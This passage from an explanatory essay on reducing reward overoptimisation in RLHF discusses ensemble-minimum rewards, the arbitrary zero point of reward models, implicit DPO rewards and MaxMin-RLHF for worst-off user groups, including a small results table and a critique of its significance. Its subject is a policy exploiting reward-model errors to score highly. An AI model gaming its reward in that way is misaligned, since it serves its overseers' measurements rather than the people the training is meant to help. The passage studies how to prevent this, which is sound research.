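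Rob had never seen lava, so his belief about its weight stayed as wide as his prior. An ensemble can lack this safeguard, because reward models that learned from similar data can agree about unfamiliar text for no good reason. Even if their errors were independent, five models that each had a 10% chance of overrating a bad response would all overrate one in 100,000 bad responses, and training searches an enormous number of responses for high scores.

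Making the models more different helps somewhat. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports earlier work in which ensembles were more effective when each member was pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so the paper's method uses one shared network and gives each member only its own final layer. Computing the minimum across members then takes little compute, but members that share most of their parameters seem likely to share more errors.

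By 2025, taking the lowest score had become a standard baseline, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it as one. In the 2026 tests by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, planning for the worst-case reward did worse than ignoring it, though their method didn't use an ensemble.

The choice of zero for each reward model is a problem here too, because it can change which model gives the lowest score, and so which response is chosen. The comparison data can't determine this zero. A comparison between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged.

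*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this by choosing a reference point. It trains several language models directly on comparisons and treats each one as an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more likely that model makes it than the original model does. It subtracts from each score an average over responses to the same prompt that the model didn't train on, and then takes the minimum. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constants, but taking the minimum still doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

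### The worst-off group of users

Disagreement between reward models can also reflect disagreement between people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of users its own reward function r_u and choose the policy that maximises

min over u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β·(distance from the original model),

where x is a prompt and y the response. The minimum is outside the expectation, so this is a per-policy minimum.

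The per-policy minimum differs from the lowest score in the same way as for one visit to the hall. Leaving aside the distance penalty, training on the lowest score favours a response that helps both groups a little, while the per-policy minimum may favour a coin toss between two responses that each help only one group. Each user then gets a useless answer half the time. Each group's score is also averaged over prompts, so a model that serves one group well on cookery and the other well on medicine can have a high worst case, even if each group gets poor answers on the other subject.

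To learn the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly assign each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retrain each model on the users assigned to it. They then train the language model in steps, each time improving the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

The first test of the new method used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while the new method made them both positive and short.

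In a larger test, GPT-4 played the users. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original one, judged by the second group's preferences, for three pairs of groups:

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
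|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is between 2 and 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test is too small to show how much of the gain comes from the worst-case objective and how much from balanced data.

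The distance penalty does restore one thing that the linear program lacked. *MPO* (2025) shows that the MaxMin objective amounts to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights. For fixed weights qu, the best policy is unique and gives response y a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) · exp( Σ qu·r_u(x, y) / β ), summing over the groups u.

The worst mixture therefore determines the maximin policy, as it did with the randomness bonus. This holds for exact optimisation, but training a neural network step by step may stop before reaching that policy.

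It also takes the reward functions as given. Each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero, and the printed algorithm compares the groups' average rewards without adjusting for it, so a group may count as worst off only because its reward model gives low scores. Subtracting each group's average reward under the original model would fix this. The algorithm would then favour the group that has gained least from training, but it would give no extra help to a group that the original model already served badly.
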